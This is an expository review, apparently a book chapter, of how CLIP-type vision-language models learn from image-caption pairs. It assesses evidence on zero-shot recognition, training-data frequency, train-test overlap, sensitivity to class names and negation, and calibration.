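where *s*(*i*, *j*) is the cosine between image *i* and caption *j*. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, sets how much a difference in cosine matters. The fraction is the softmax probability of the true caption. A second loss of the same form measures how well each caption picks out its own image, and the total is the average of the two.

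Suppose a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.1. A zebra photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own caption, 0.2 with a caption about a horse and 0.1 with one about a lorry. The true caption has a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the words of each image's caption. This is hard because people write many different things about similar pictures. The network learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted the caption's words regardless of order. Matching images with captions instead of predicting words made learning another four times faster.

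### Captions as labels

The text encoder turns the user's phrase for each class into a vector, and the class's score is the dot product of that vector and the image vector. The last layer of an ordinary classifier does the same calculation with weights learned from labelled images, so the text vectors take the place of those weights.

CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. "Zero-shot" here means only that the model had no labelled images from the task's own training set, so it may still have seen pictures of the classes. A photograph captioned "zebra at the waterhole" is in effect a labelled image of a zebra, so many of CLIP's classes are seen classes by the older definition.

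*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) shows how many class labels the captions in pretraining data can contain. The researchers searched the titles and descriptions of about 15 million Flickr images, a public collection called YFCC-15M, for the names of ImageNet classes. Keeping only the images whose text named exactly one class gave them 1.7 million labelled images for 953 of the 1,000 classes, with between one and 280,351 images per class.

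Fang and colleagues then took an image network that had learned from the YFCC pictures without any text, and trained it further as an ordinary classifier with these labels. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Labels from a simple search for class names were therefore enough to get nearly all of CLIP's accuracy from this collection. This shows that a good zero-shot score on ImageNet can come almost entirely from classes that had labels in the training data, although it does not prove that CLIP learns from the names in the same way.

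### Counting concepts in images and text

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training images per class. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, using class names from the classification tests and nouns from captions or prompts in the others. They counted how often each concept appeared in five public training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. They tested ten CLIP-type models and 24 text-to-image models.

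The researchers counted a training pair only if both the caption and the image contained the concept. For captions, they reduced words to their basic forms and built an index from each word to the captions that use it. A name of several words counted as present if all its words occurred, so "a stone lion by the sea" would match "sea lion". For images, they used RAM++, a program that detects which items from a list appear in a picture. They gave it a description of each concept, written by GPT-4, and set a strict threshold to avoid false matches. The image check should also remove most false caption matches like the "sea lion" example.

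Checking both the image and the caption was necessary because captions often do not describe the picture. In YFCC-15M, 36% of pairs had no concept in common between image and text, and in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, 5% had none. Udandarao and colleagues also inspected 200 random pairs from each set by hand and judged 40.5% of the YFCC-15M pairs and 7% of the LAION-400M pairs to be mismatched, close to the automatic figures.

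Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's count in the training data. This held for all ten CLIP-type models, for both classification and finding the right image or caption, and with three prompt wordings. In the two smallest training sets, accuracy dipped for some of the most frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that many of these concepts have names with several meanings, such as "watch" and "fly", or cover things that look very different.

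The table gives the average accuracy for four of the models by the number of matching training images. ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of image network, and ViT-L-14 is larger than ViT-B-32. CC-3M and CC-12M are web collections of about 3 and 12 million pairs.

| Training set and model | 0 images | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
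| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B-32 | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

### Ten images compared with ten thousand

For the third model in the table, a straight line through the four non-zero groups, each placed at its midpoint on the logarithmic scale, gives

accuracy ≈ 42% + 6.1% × log₁₀(number of images)

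By this formula, the LAION model is right about 48% of the time on a class with ten training images and 67% on a class with ten thousand. For the CC-3M model, the same calculation gives 17% and 49%. Each tenfold increase in images adds about six points to the LAION model's accuracy, so adding 90 images to a class that has 10 helps as much as adding 9,000 to a class that has 1,000. Udandarao and colleagues call this an exponential need for data. The formula is only a rough fit, since the actual steps in the table are 4, 5 and 9 points.

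The same figures can support a more favourable reading. An accuracy of 48% on classes with only ten images out of 400 million suggests that the model uses much of what it learned from other classes. The gap between rare and common classes is also much smaller in the large training set than in the small one. But part of this could come from the counting method, which misses some images.

The formula compares different classes, so it does not predict what would happen if someone added 9,990 images of one rare class. Rare classes may be harder for other reasons, because many are bird species or aircraft models that closely resemble others in the same test. The concepts also come from tests of very different difficulty, since CIFAR-10 has ten possible answers and ImageNet has 1,000. Hascoet and colleagues' correlation between word frequency and accuracy had a similar weakness.

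Udandarao and colleagues tested whether frequent concepts do well only because some of their training images closely resemble the test images. From a set of 200 million training images, they removed the 50 million most similar to the ImageNet validation images and retrained. Accuracy fell, but it was still higher for more frequent concepts. The control is incomplete because they chose which images to remove by similarity to ImageNet alone, then evaluated the model on all the tests. Training images very similar to those in the other tests may have remained.

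They also examined models trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions, in which concepts occur at different frequencies than on the web. Accuracy again rose with frequency. This is better evidence that frequency itself matters. If rare classes did badly only because they are hard to recognise, changing the frequencies should weaken the relation. The experiment still compares different classes, though, and some that are rare on the web may also be rare in the artificial set.

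### Concepts with a count of zero

Concepts with a count of zero should be the closest thing to unseen classes in these data. Udandarao and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because low counts are unreliable, but they report them separately and conclude that accuracy is significantly lower on them than on other concepts. The difference is clear in the smaller training sets. With CC-3M, accuracy is 5.1% at a count of zero and 13.9% at one to ten images.

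The LAION-400M models do not fit this conclusion. Two of the three were slightly more accurate on concepts with a count of zero than on those with one to ten images, and the third was almost equally accurate on both. These models may be able to recognise classes without having seen pictures of them, but it is at least as likely that many of the zeros are wrong. RAM++ misses some images because of its strict threshold, and in a set of 400 million, even a low miss rate can leave hundreds of pictures of a concept uncounted. A caption may also use a different name for the class. Someone would have to search by hand for images of these concepts to find out which explanation is right.

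The low accuracy in the small sets is also an unreliable measure of recognition without examples. The CC-3M model reached only 20% accuracy on ImageNet as a whole, so it had little knowledge to transfer.

### A test made of rare classes

Over two thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training sets, relative to the size of the sets. Mostly the same concepts were rare in each set, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so combining several web collections would not fill the gaps. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Half of them have fewer than about 100 matching images in that set. The test contains 130,000 images, which the researchers checked by hand. They used only images dated after January 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on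 them.

All 40 models were less accurate on this test than on ImageNet. Udandarao and colleagues describe the drop as up to 20%, but in their full results accuracy fell by more than 20 points for 26 models and by almost 37 for one. The table shows four of the 40. The first three use the same network architecture but differ in their training data.

| Training data | Model | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Difference |
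|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | ViT-L-14 | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L-14 | 72.7% | 46.6% | 26.2 |
| DataComp | ViT-L-14 | 79.2% | 63.0% | 16.2 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H-14 | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

The DataComp model beats OpenAI's by less than four points on ImageNet but by almost 18 on the rare classes. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on rare classes, and changing the training data can close much of the gap between the two. The results do not show whether DataComp helps because it has more images of the rare classes or because its images and captions are better.

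The drop may also overstate the effect of rarity. The 290 classes include many birds, snakes and aircraft that are hard to tell apart. But the test has fewer than a third as many possible answers as ImageNet, which makes it easier. A set of common classes matched for visual similarity would give a fairer comparison.

### Why CLIP copes better with changed images

CLIP loses less accuracy than earlier models when the test images differ from ordinary photographs, and researchers have often taken this as a sign that it generalises beyond its training data. On ImageNetV2, a new collection of images made by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points, while CLIP loses about six.

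More accurate models usually do better on changed images too, so Fang and colleagues use a measure called effective robustness. They first plot the accuracy of many ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet and on the changed images, and fit a curve β to the points. The effective robustness of a new model is

accuracy on changed images − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

It is positive if the model does better on the changed images than an ImageNet-trained model of the same ImageNet accuracy would.

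Fang and colleagues tested whether learning from text makes CLIP robust. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained a CLIP model on the images with their text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Neither changing the prompts nor using a contrastive loss, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart, explained the difference. Earlier studies had found that the number of training images affects accuracy but not effective robustness.

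Models trained on YFCC-15M were more robust than models trained on ImageNet, even when they learned almost nothing from the text. Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training images is the main cause. Their comparison of text and labels on the same images is strong evidence at that scale. But the CLIP model in that comparison reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP models, so text might still contribute to robustness in larger training runs. The experiments also do not show which property of the images matters. A varied training set might teach more general features, or it might contain the kinds of images used in the test.

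### Removing near-copies and retraining

Some test images may have been in the training data. According to *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024), Radford and colleagues looked for duplicates and found no significant overlap with ImageNet, but a 5% overlap with CIFAR-100 that improved CLIP's score. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because OpenAI has not released the data. Finding no duplicates also would not show that the classes are new, since a training set can contain thousands of zebra photographs without including any from the test.

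Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used the public LAION-400M instead. They found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings. Accuracy rose with similarity to the training images. A model trained on LAION recognised 35% of the sketches with no similar training image and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. This is again a correlation, and unusual sketches may be harder to recognise whatever the training data.

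They therefore retrained without the similar images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that image was. This made LAION as dissimilar to the sketches as ImageNet is. It removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to reach only about 14%.

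Near-copies therefore account for about five points of the model's accuracy on sketches, and some 30 points of its advantage over ImageNet-trained models remain. The researchers retrained the model without the near-copies, so the removal caused the five-point drop. But they removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled a sketch in the test, and most other sketches stayed in the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether CLIP could learn to recognise sketched dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs alone.

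### Removing a whole style

A follow-up from the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the style altogether. The group first labelled 19,000 LAION images as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They trained style classifiers on most of these, then ran the classifiers on a 200-million-image version of LAION. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images sorted into each style belonged there, which gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The earlier experiment's training set was at least 6.4% renditions, even after the removal of near-copies.

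They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested the models on images they had also sorted by style.

| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images that the first set lacks, so the first and third rows alone don't prove that renditions make the difference. The second row is strong evidence that they do, because that model's training set had no ambiguous images beyond sorting errors, and accuracy still rose to 40.8%. The ratio between the first and third models' accuracy was similar for training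 sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger sets, but they did not test this.

The two retraining results can both be true. CLIP does not need a near-copy of a test image, but much of its accuracy on an unusual style depends on training on other images in that style. But the 2024 paper disputes the earlier paper's conclusion that CLIP's results come from learning more general features. Some transfer does occur. The model trained only on photographs still names 17.8% of renditions correctly, and models trained on more photographs need fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

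These experiments removed styles and near-copies but kept the classes, so they measure domain shift rather than recognition of unseen classes. Researchers could test recognition of unseen classes by deleting every image and caption of a few hundred classes, retraining, and comparing the result with a model trained after removing the same number of random images. This should be feasible, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained each of their models in several days on one machine with at most eight graphics processors. The main difficulty would be finding all the images of a class, especially those whose captions do not name it.

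### Rare classes since 2025

The Let It Wag! results come from models available in 2024, so they do not measure what the best models can do in 2026. Results from repeating the test today would be harder to interpret, because its pictures came from the public web and newer models may have trained on some of them. The test also covers only models that score a fixed list of phrases, whereas a general multimodal model answers in its own words.

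With such a model, a program has to match the answer to a class before anyone can score it. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that search a list of names for the closest match, and point out that this step can lose information. If the model answers "Mercury", the search cannot distinguish the planet from the metal. Errors in matching, as well as in recognition, may therefore lower the score.

Zhou and colleagues' 2025 system, KnowCoL, avoids this step, but its 29.1% on unseen entities is the developers' own figure. These entities were unseen only in the sense that they were absent from the benchmark's six million training examples. Some of the landmarks, animals and plants may have appeared in the web images already used to train KnowCoL's CLIP networks.

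## Stress tests that change the class description

In a CLIP-type model, the encoded phrase for each class takes the place of learned classifier weights, so rewording a phrase changes the classifier. To measure the effect, researchers keep the trained model and the test images fixed and change only the text.

A drop in accuracy can have three causes. The text encoder may give two names for the same species very different vectors. The image encoder may miss a detail that the description mentions. Or the two vectors may be poorly aligned, so that both contain the information but the cosine between them does not reflect it. Training an ordinary classifier on the image vectors can help narrow this down. If it separates the classes well, the image encoder is probably not the main problem.

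### Names and templates

Biologists usually label species by their scientific names, which are rare in web captions. In *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023) replaced scientific names such as *Lepus timidus* with common ones such as "mountain hare". They also checked how many of the scientific names occur in LAION-400M, the training data of the models they tested. The table gives results for the smaller model.

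| Test set | Accuracy with scientific names | Accuracy with common names | Scientific names found in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 6.1% | 56.0% | 190 of 200 |
| Semi-Aves (birds) | 7.1% | 39.8% | 173 of 200 |
| Semi-iNaturalist (all kinds of organism) | 6.8% | 13.5% | 468 of 810 |
| Flowers102 | 66.4% | 61.9% | 98 of 102 |

Both columns used the same images, so the image encoder captures far more about the birds than the scientific names bring out, and the problem is in the text. Names missing from the training captions, the cause Parashar and colleagues give, cannot be the whole explanation, since 95% of the scientific names in the first row do occur there. How often a name occurs, and whether it occurs next to a picture of the species, probably matters more. Using whichever name is more frequent in the captions, which requires access to the training data, gave 58.4%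 on the birds in the first row and 68.4% on the flowers.

Another remedy is to train on several kinds of name. *BioCLIP* (2023) describes a biology model trained on a mixture of common names, scientific names and full taxonomic names. However, a model can be equally accurate with two kinds of name and still give different answers for many images. *Beyond Naming Accuracy* (Li and Zhang, 2026) reports that BioCLIP's successor, BioCLIP2, scored 34.97% with common names and 34.94% with scientific names on camera-trap photographs with 154 candidate species, but its answer changed on 52.9% of the images. Only the common name gave the right species on 7.2% of the images, only the scientific name did on another 7.2%, and the two names gave different wrong species on 38.5%.

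The wording around the species name can also change the answer. Li and Zhang wrote 24 sentences that all describe a photograph of the species, such as "a photo of" and "this photograph shows". On average, switching between two of these sentences changed BioCLIP2's answer on 40.8% of the camera-trap images and that of a larger model, BioCLIP 2.5 Huge, on 37.3%. Which model looked more consistent depended on the choice of sentences, so a robustness test with only a few prompts can favour the wrong model. On images from new camera-trap sequences, they compared the models on 4,356 sets of four sentences, each with two "photo" and two "photograph" sentences. The larger model was clearly more consistent on 1,526 sets and BioCLIP2 on 43, and the rest were inconclusive.

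Recognition of common objects is less sensitive to the class description. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested SigLIP 2, a newer model of the CLIP type, on ImageNet. Replacing the WordNet class names with clearer ones raised accuracy from 81.1% to 83.5%. Accuracy with individual templates ranged from 79.9% to 84.5%, and averaging the vectors of several templates gave about 85%. Averaging also helped the other four models they tested. It was less dependable on wildlife. Li and Zhang found that averaging four prompts for BioCLIP2 scored 1.2 points below the best single prompt on one test set and 0.3 points above it on another.

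Volkov and colleagues also classified images by comparing them with labelled photographs instead of phrases. With one photograph per class, SigLIP 2 reached only 46.6%, and it needed between 250 and 500 per class to match its accuracy with phrases. For common classes, a phrase is therefore a much better description than a single photograph, whereas Chao and colleagues had found the reverse for word vectors.

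Zero-shot recognition can still be almost useless with local names. In *IchthyoNoma*, Nazim-E-Alam, Rahman and Morol (2026) tested BioCLIP2 on seven kinds of freshwater fish from Bangladesh. On one of two image collections, it scored 72.4% with English names, 70.0% with scientific names and 35.8% with Bengali names in Latin letters. With names in Bengali script, its average accuracy over the seven kinds was 14.2%, about the same as guessing. On the other collection, scientific names did better than English ones. Replacing *Catla catla* with its synonym *Gibelion catla* raised accuracy there by 5.1 points, while another synonym, *Labeo catla*, lowered it by 3.5.

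The text encoder is the likely cause of the Bengali failure, because the image vectors stayed the same. Jina CLIP v2, a multilingual model, did better with Bengali script on the first collection (21.9%), but it was right on only 29.4% of the images with English names, so better language coverage did not make up for a lack of training on fish.

Some methods train the text encoder to treat synonyms alike. *SynCLIP* (2026) tests one in object detection, where a model must also locate the object. On classes without labelled training boxes, replacing names with synonyms lowered the scores of two earlier systems by 8.8 and 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, and lowered the score of the system trained this way by 4.4. New training can also make a model sensitive to wording in new ways. The model in *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) scored 3.3% on one test set with the usual short prompt and 42.1% with "a photo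 of a". The paper suggests that training on longer phrases left the text encoder unable to handle short ones.

### Descriptions and random words

When a class name is a poor description, adding detail seems likely to help. Menon and Vondrick proposed asking a language model for visual features of each class and adding each one to the name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". A class's score is the average cosine similarity between the image and its phrases.

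*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the meaning of the added text matters by replacing it with nonsense. It used 30 phrases per class with random words or character strings, such as "foot loud". The table gives average accuracy over eight test sets with a small CLIP model.

| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
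| Descriptions written by GPT-3 | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| Descriptions belonging to another class | 55.0% |
| A broad category where one applies, such as "food" | 59.0% |

Random text raised accuracy as much as real descriptions did, so most of the gain probably comes from averaging over many phrases. With a larger CLIP model, the two again gave almost the same accuracy, at 69.0% and 69.1%. But descriptions taken from another class lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, so meaning still has some effect.

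Swapping descriptions between classes lowered accuracy by 9.7 points on satellite images and 3.5 on ImageNet, but on the 200 bird species accuracy was 52.5% with either the right or the wrong descriptions. The descriptions seem to help distinguish a river from a motorway but not one sparrow species from another. This is a serious limit for zero-shot recognition, which needs descriptions most for unfamiliar classes that resemble known ones. The swap does not show whether the text encoder loses the details, the image encoder misses them, or the alignment fails to connect them.

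The broad category helped more, especially when a class name was ambiguous or vague. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, and adding "breed" makes clear which is meant. On satellite images, whose labels include "industrial" and "residential", adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%. Real descriptions still added 0.7 points on average to a system that already used random words and categories.

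A model might use descriptions better if it were trained on them. *BioCAP* (2025) describes a biology model trained with synthetic captions that mention visible traits. When given species names, the model was on average 8.8 points more accurate than BioCLIP across ten test sets. Repeating the swap with this model would show whether it also uses the right description at test time.

### Errors in the attribute table

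Attribute tables also contain mistakes, which are faults in the class description rather than in either encoder. In the earlier example of Direct Attribute Prediction, zebra scored 0.648 and donkey 0.072. If someone enters "no stripes" for zebra by mistake, its score falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072, which ties it with donkey even though all the detectors work as before. In a table with 85 attributes, a single error matters less, unless it affects the only attribute that separates two classes.

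Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Curriculum Learning for Zero-Shot Learning*, distinguish two problems with the attribute table. It may describe a class incorrectly, because people rated the animals subjectively or because the counts of bird attributes contain errors. It may also describe the class correctly but not match a particular photograph, as when the tail of a rhinoceros auklet is out of view. Their method starts training with the photographs that best fit the table and gradually gives more weight to the others. It also revises the table using the attributes that the model detects in the training images.

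Revising the attribute table from images has led to reported improvements on the standard animal, bird and scene datasets. The original tables contain an unknown number of errors, so these results do not show how fast accuracy falls as errors increase. The method also works directly only for seen classes. A more informative test would change a known share of the entries for unseen classes and leave the detectors unchanged, as Wang, Ye and Gupta did when they deleted links from their knowledge graph. One trial should change entries at random, and another should change the attributes that separate similar classes, since errors in those attributes are likely to do more damage.

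### Negation

Some descriptions depend on what is absent, such as "no fracture visible". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tests such phrases with NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, the model searches for images that fit a request such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it chooses the correct caption for an image from four, which may say that an object is present, that an object is absent, or both. A language model reworded the captions to add variety.

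On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption named an object in the picture. When the right caption only said that something was absent, CLIP chose it 3% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that matched nouns and ignored "not" would make this mistake. For a photograph of a dog, it would choose the false caption "this image does not include a dog" over the true caption "this image does not include a cat", because only the dog is in the picture. Larger and newer models of the same type did no better overall.

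Alhamoud and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on about ten million web images with new captions that mention absent objects, and used multiple-choice questions in some of the training. The table shows results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A search counts as successful if the right image is among the first five results.

| Further training of CLIP | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
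|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation and multiple-choice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on captions with negation improved search with negation by 9.8 points, but training on the original captions, the control in the second row, already improved it by 6.5. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training gave the best result on the multiple-choice task, but made both kinds of search worse than training on the original captions did. The repair also helped on video, raising multiple-choice accuracy from 32.1% to 44.9%. But Alhamoud and colleagues produced the training and test captions in similar ways, with the same language model, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the style.

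*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this doubt by comparing several repaired models in a search task. By the usual measure, whether the original image is among the top results, all of them beat CLIP. A multimodal language model then judged whether the retrieved images contained what the query asked for and lacked what it ruled out. By this measure, all but one were only marginally better than CLIP. The exception, NegCLIP, had also trained on captions that differ in word order or in the position of objects. The judge can make mistakes, but it tests negation directly, whereas a model can improve on the usual measure just by matching the rest of the caption better.

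Researchers disagree about which part of CLIP causes its failures on negation. Alhamoud and colleagues plotted text vectors and found that those for "dog" and "no dog" overlapped, which suggests the text encoder is at fault. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the vector of each phrase from that of its negation. The differences were about 31% as long as a full text vector and pointed in similar directions for different objects. When used to rank images, they put the right image first in about 70% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The text encoder's output therefore does reflect "not", though a plot of the main dimensions could easily hide such a small difference. The paper attributes the failures to how CLIP compares image and text vectors.

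*Know-Thy-Not* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why this comparison may fail. In its simplified model, every concept has its own direction in the shared space, and the score for "a cat without a dog" is

score = *a*(cat) × *b*(cat) + *a*(dog) × *b*(dog)

where *a* is the strength of a concept in the image, which is never negative, and *b* is its weight in the text vector. To rank a picture of a cat alone above one that also shows a dog, *b*(dog) has to be negative. But the correct training images for this phrase contain no dog, so *a*(dog) is zero and *b*(dog) has no effect on their scores. Since the text vector has a fixed length, training does best to put all of it into *b*(cat) and leave *b*(dog) at zero. Both pictures then get the same score.

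The derivation relies on the part of training that draws matching pairs together. Training on false captions could still push *b*(dog) below zero, which may be why the multiple-choice questions helped. The derivation therefore explains why ordinary training does not teach negation, but it does not rule out that other training could.

Other repairs leave the encoders unchanged. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) proposes a small program that finds the denied object in a caption and lowers the score if the image seems to contain it. This relies on CLIP's strength in recognising objects that are present. *Not Just What's There* (2026) describes another add-on, which kept CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and Caltech101, two tests without negation. CoN-CLIP, an earlier repair that retrained the model, lost accuracy on both, especially ImageNet.

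*NegVQA* (2025) reports that 20 models that answer in their own words also have significant trouble with negation. Accuracy first fell and then rose as model size increased, so results from small models may not hold for the largest ones.

### Whether "sparrow" implies "bird"

A CLIP-type model computes the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase separately, so it can choose "sparrow" among species without choosing "bird" among broad categories. Models that answer in words can also contradict themselves. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) finds that open models sometimes name the species correctly but its broader group incorrectly. They often get individual levels of a hierarchy right but seldom the whole path from the broadest group to the species. The paper's title attributes the problem to the language model that produces the answer rather than to the image encoder.

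The opposite error, naming the correct group but the wrong species, is more familiar. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash, became less accurate as the questions moved from broad groups to species. The image encoder may not be the main cause of this either. An ordinary classifier trained on the original image features of LLaVA, an open model, named 79.8% of the birds correctly. This fell to 73.2% after the features were aligned with the language model, so alignment seems to lose some of the detail.

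*Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a fix that trains a model on all levels of the hierarchy together. It improved accuracy on whole paths in four domains, but it assumes a complete and balanced hierarchy, which a newly described species may not have. A simpler fix is to ask the model only for the species and look up its group in a taxonomy. The two answers then cannot contradict each other, but if the species is wrong, the group may be too.

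Scoring should also reflect how specific an answer is. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes hierarchical precision and recall, which give partial credit for a correct but less specific answer. Suppose the correct path is plant, conifer, spruce, Norway spruce, and the model answers "conifer". That answer implies two levels, plant and conifer. Both are correct, so precision is 100%, but they are only two of the four levels in the path, so recall is 50%. The usual ImageNet score, which Hascoet and colleagues examined, would count the answer as wrong.

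### Words in the picture

Writing inside an image can act as a competing description. A CLIP-type model learns from web pictures that often contain text, so a word on a sign or label can pull the image vector towards the phrase for that word, whatever object is shown. *From What to How* (2025) compares CLIP's phrases with ordinary classifiers trained on its image vectors and finds the phrases much less robust to visible writing. This suggests that the image vectors contain enough information to tell the object from the word, and that much of the problem is in how they are aligned with the phrases. Larger models and more detailed phrases reduced the problem.

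## Tests of confidence and of rejecting unknown classes

The accuracy tests described so far use only images that belong to one of the candidate classes, so they cannot show whether an animal recogniser would label a teapot "zebra". They also count a wrong answer given with 99% confidence the same as one given with 30%. Anyone who relies on a system needs to know whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it can reject an image that fits no label on the list.

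### Why a recogniser always finds a label

A CLIP-type model chooses the candidate phrase that has the largest cosine with the image, so it always gives an answer, even when none of the phrases fits. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree that such a model labels "bird".

CLIP's probabilities assume that one of the candidate labels is right, so they do not show when an image belongs to none of them. To compute them, CLIP multiplies each cosine by 100 and applies softmax. Suppose the candidates are zebra, horse and leopard, and a photograph of a teapot has cosines of 0.20, 0.17 and 0.17 with them. After the multiplication, zebra leads by 3, which gives it e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of each other label and a probability of about 20/22, or 91%. A photograph of a zebra with cosines of 0.30, 0.27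 and 0.27 also gets 91%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

To reject an image, the system needs a threshold and a second number that is usually higher for images of listed classes than for others. *NegRefine* (2025) accepts image *x* if this number, *S*(*x*), is at least the threshold γ, and rejects it otherwise. A system can also abstain on an image of a listed class by passing it to a person when confidence is low. This works only if low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong.

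### Expected calibration error

A system is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the departure from this is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

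ECE = Σₘ (*nₘ*/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *nₘ* is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *n* is the total. Take ten predictions. Four have confidences of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and six have confidences of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
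| Above 0.5 | 6 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18. The system is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one. If it abstained on the lower bin, it would be right on 67% of the remaining images, although its average confidence there is 90%.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With all ten predictions in one bin, the average confidence is 0.70 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE falls to 10% because the two errors partly cancel. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of images and warned that ECE estimates can be strongly biased. Other studies use ten or 15 bins, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

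Confidence scores can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not help identify errors. A system that is right on 60% of images and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its wrong answers get the same confidence as its right ones.

### Calibration without data from the task

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet. Later studies covered more models and were less favourable. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 vision-language models and found that they were not reliably calibrated without adjustment. Some ordinary ImageNet classifiers had a lower expected calibration error (ECE).

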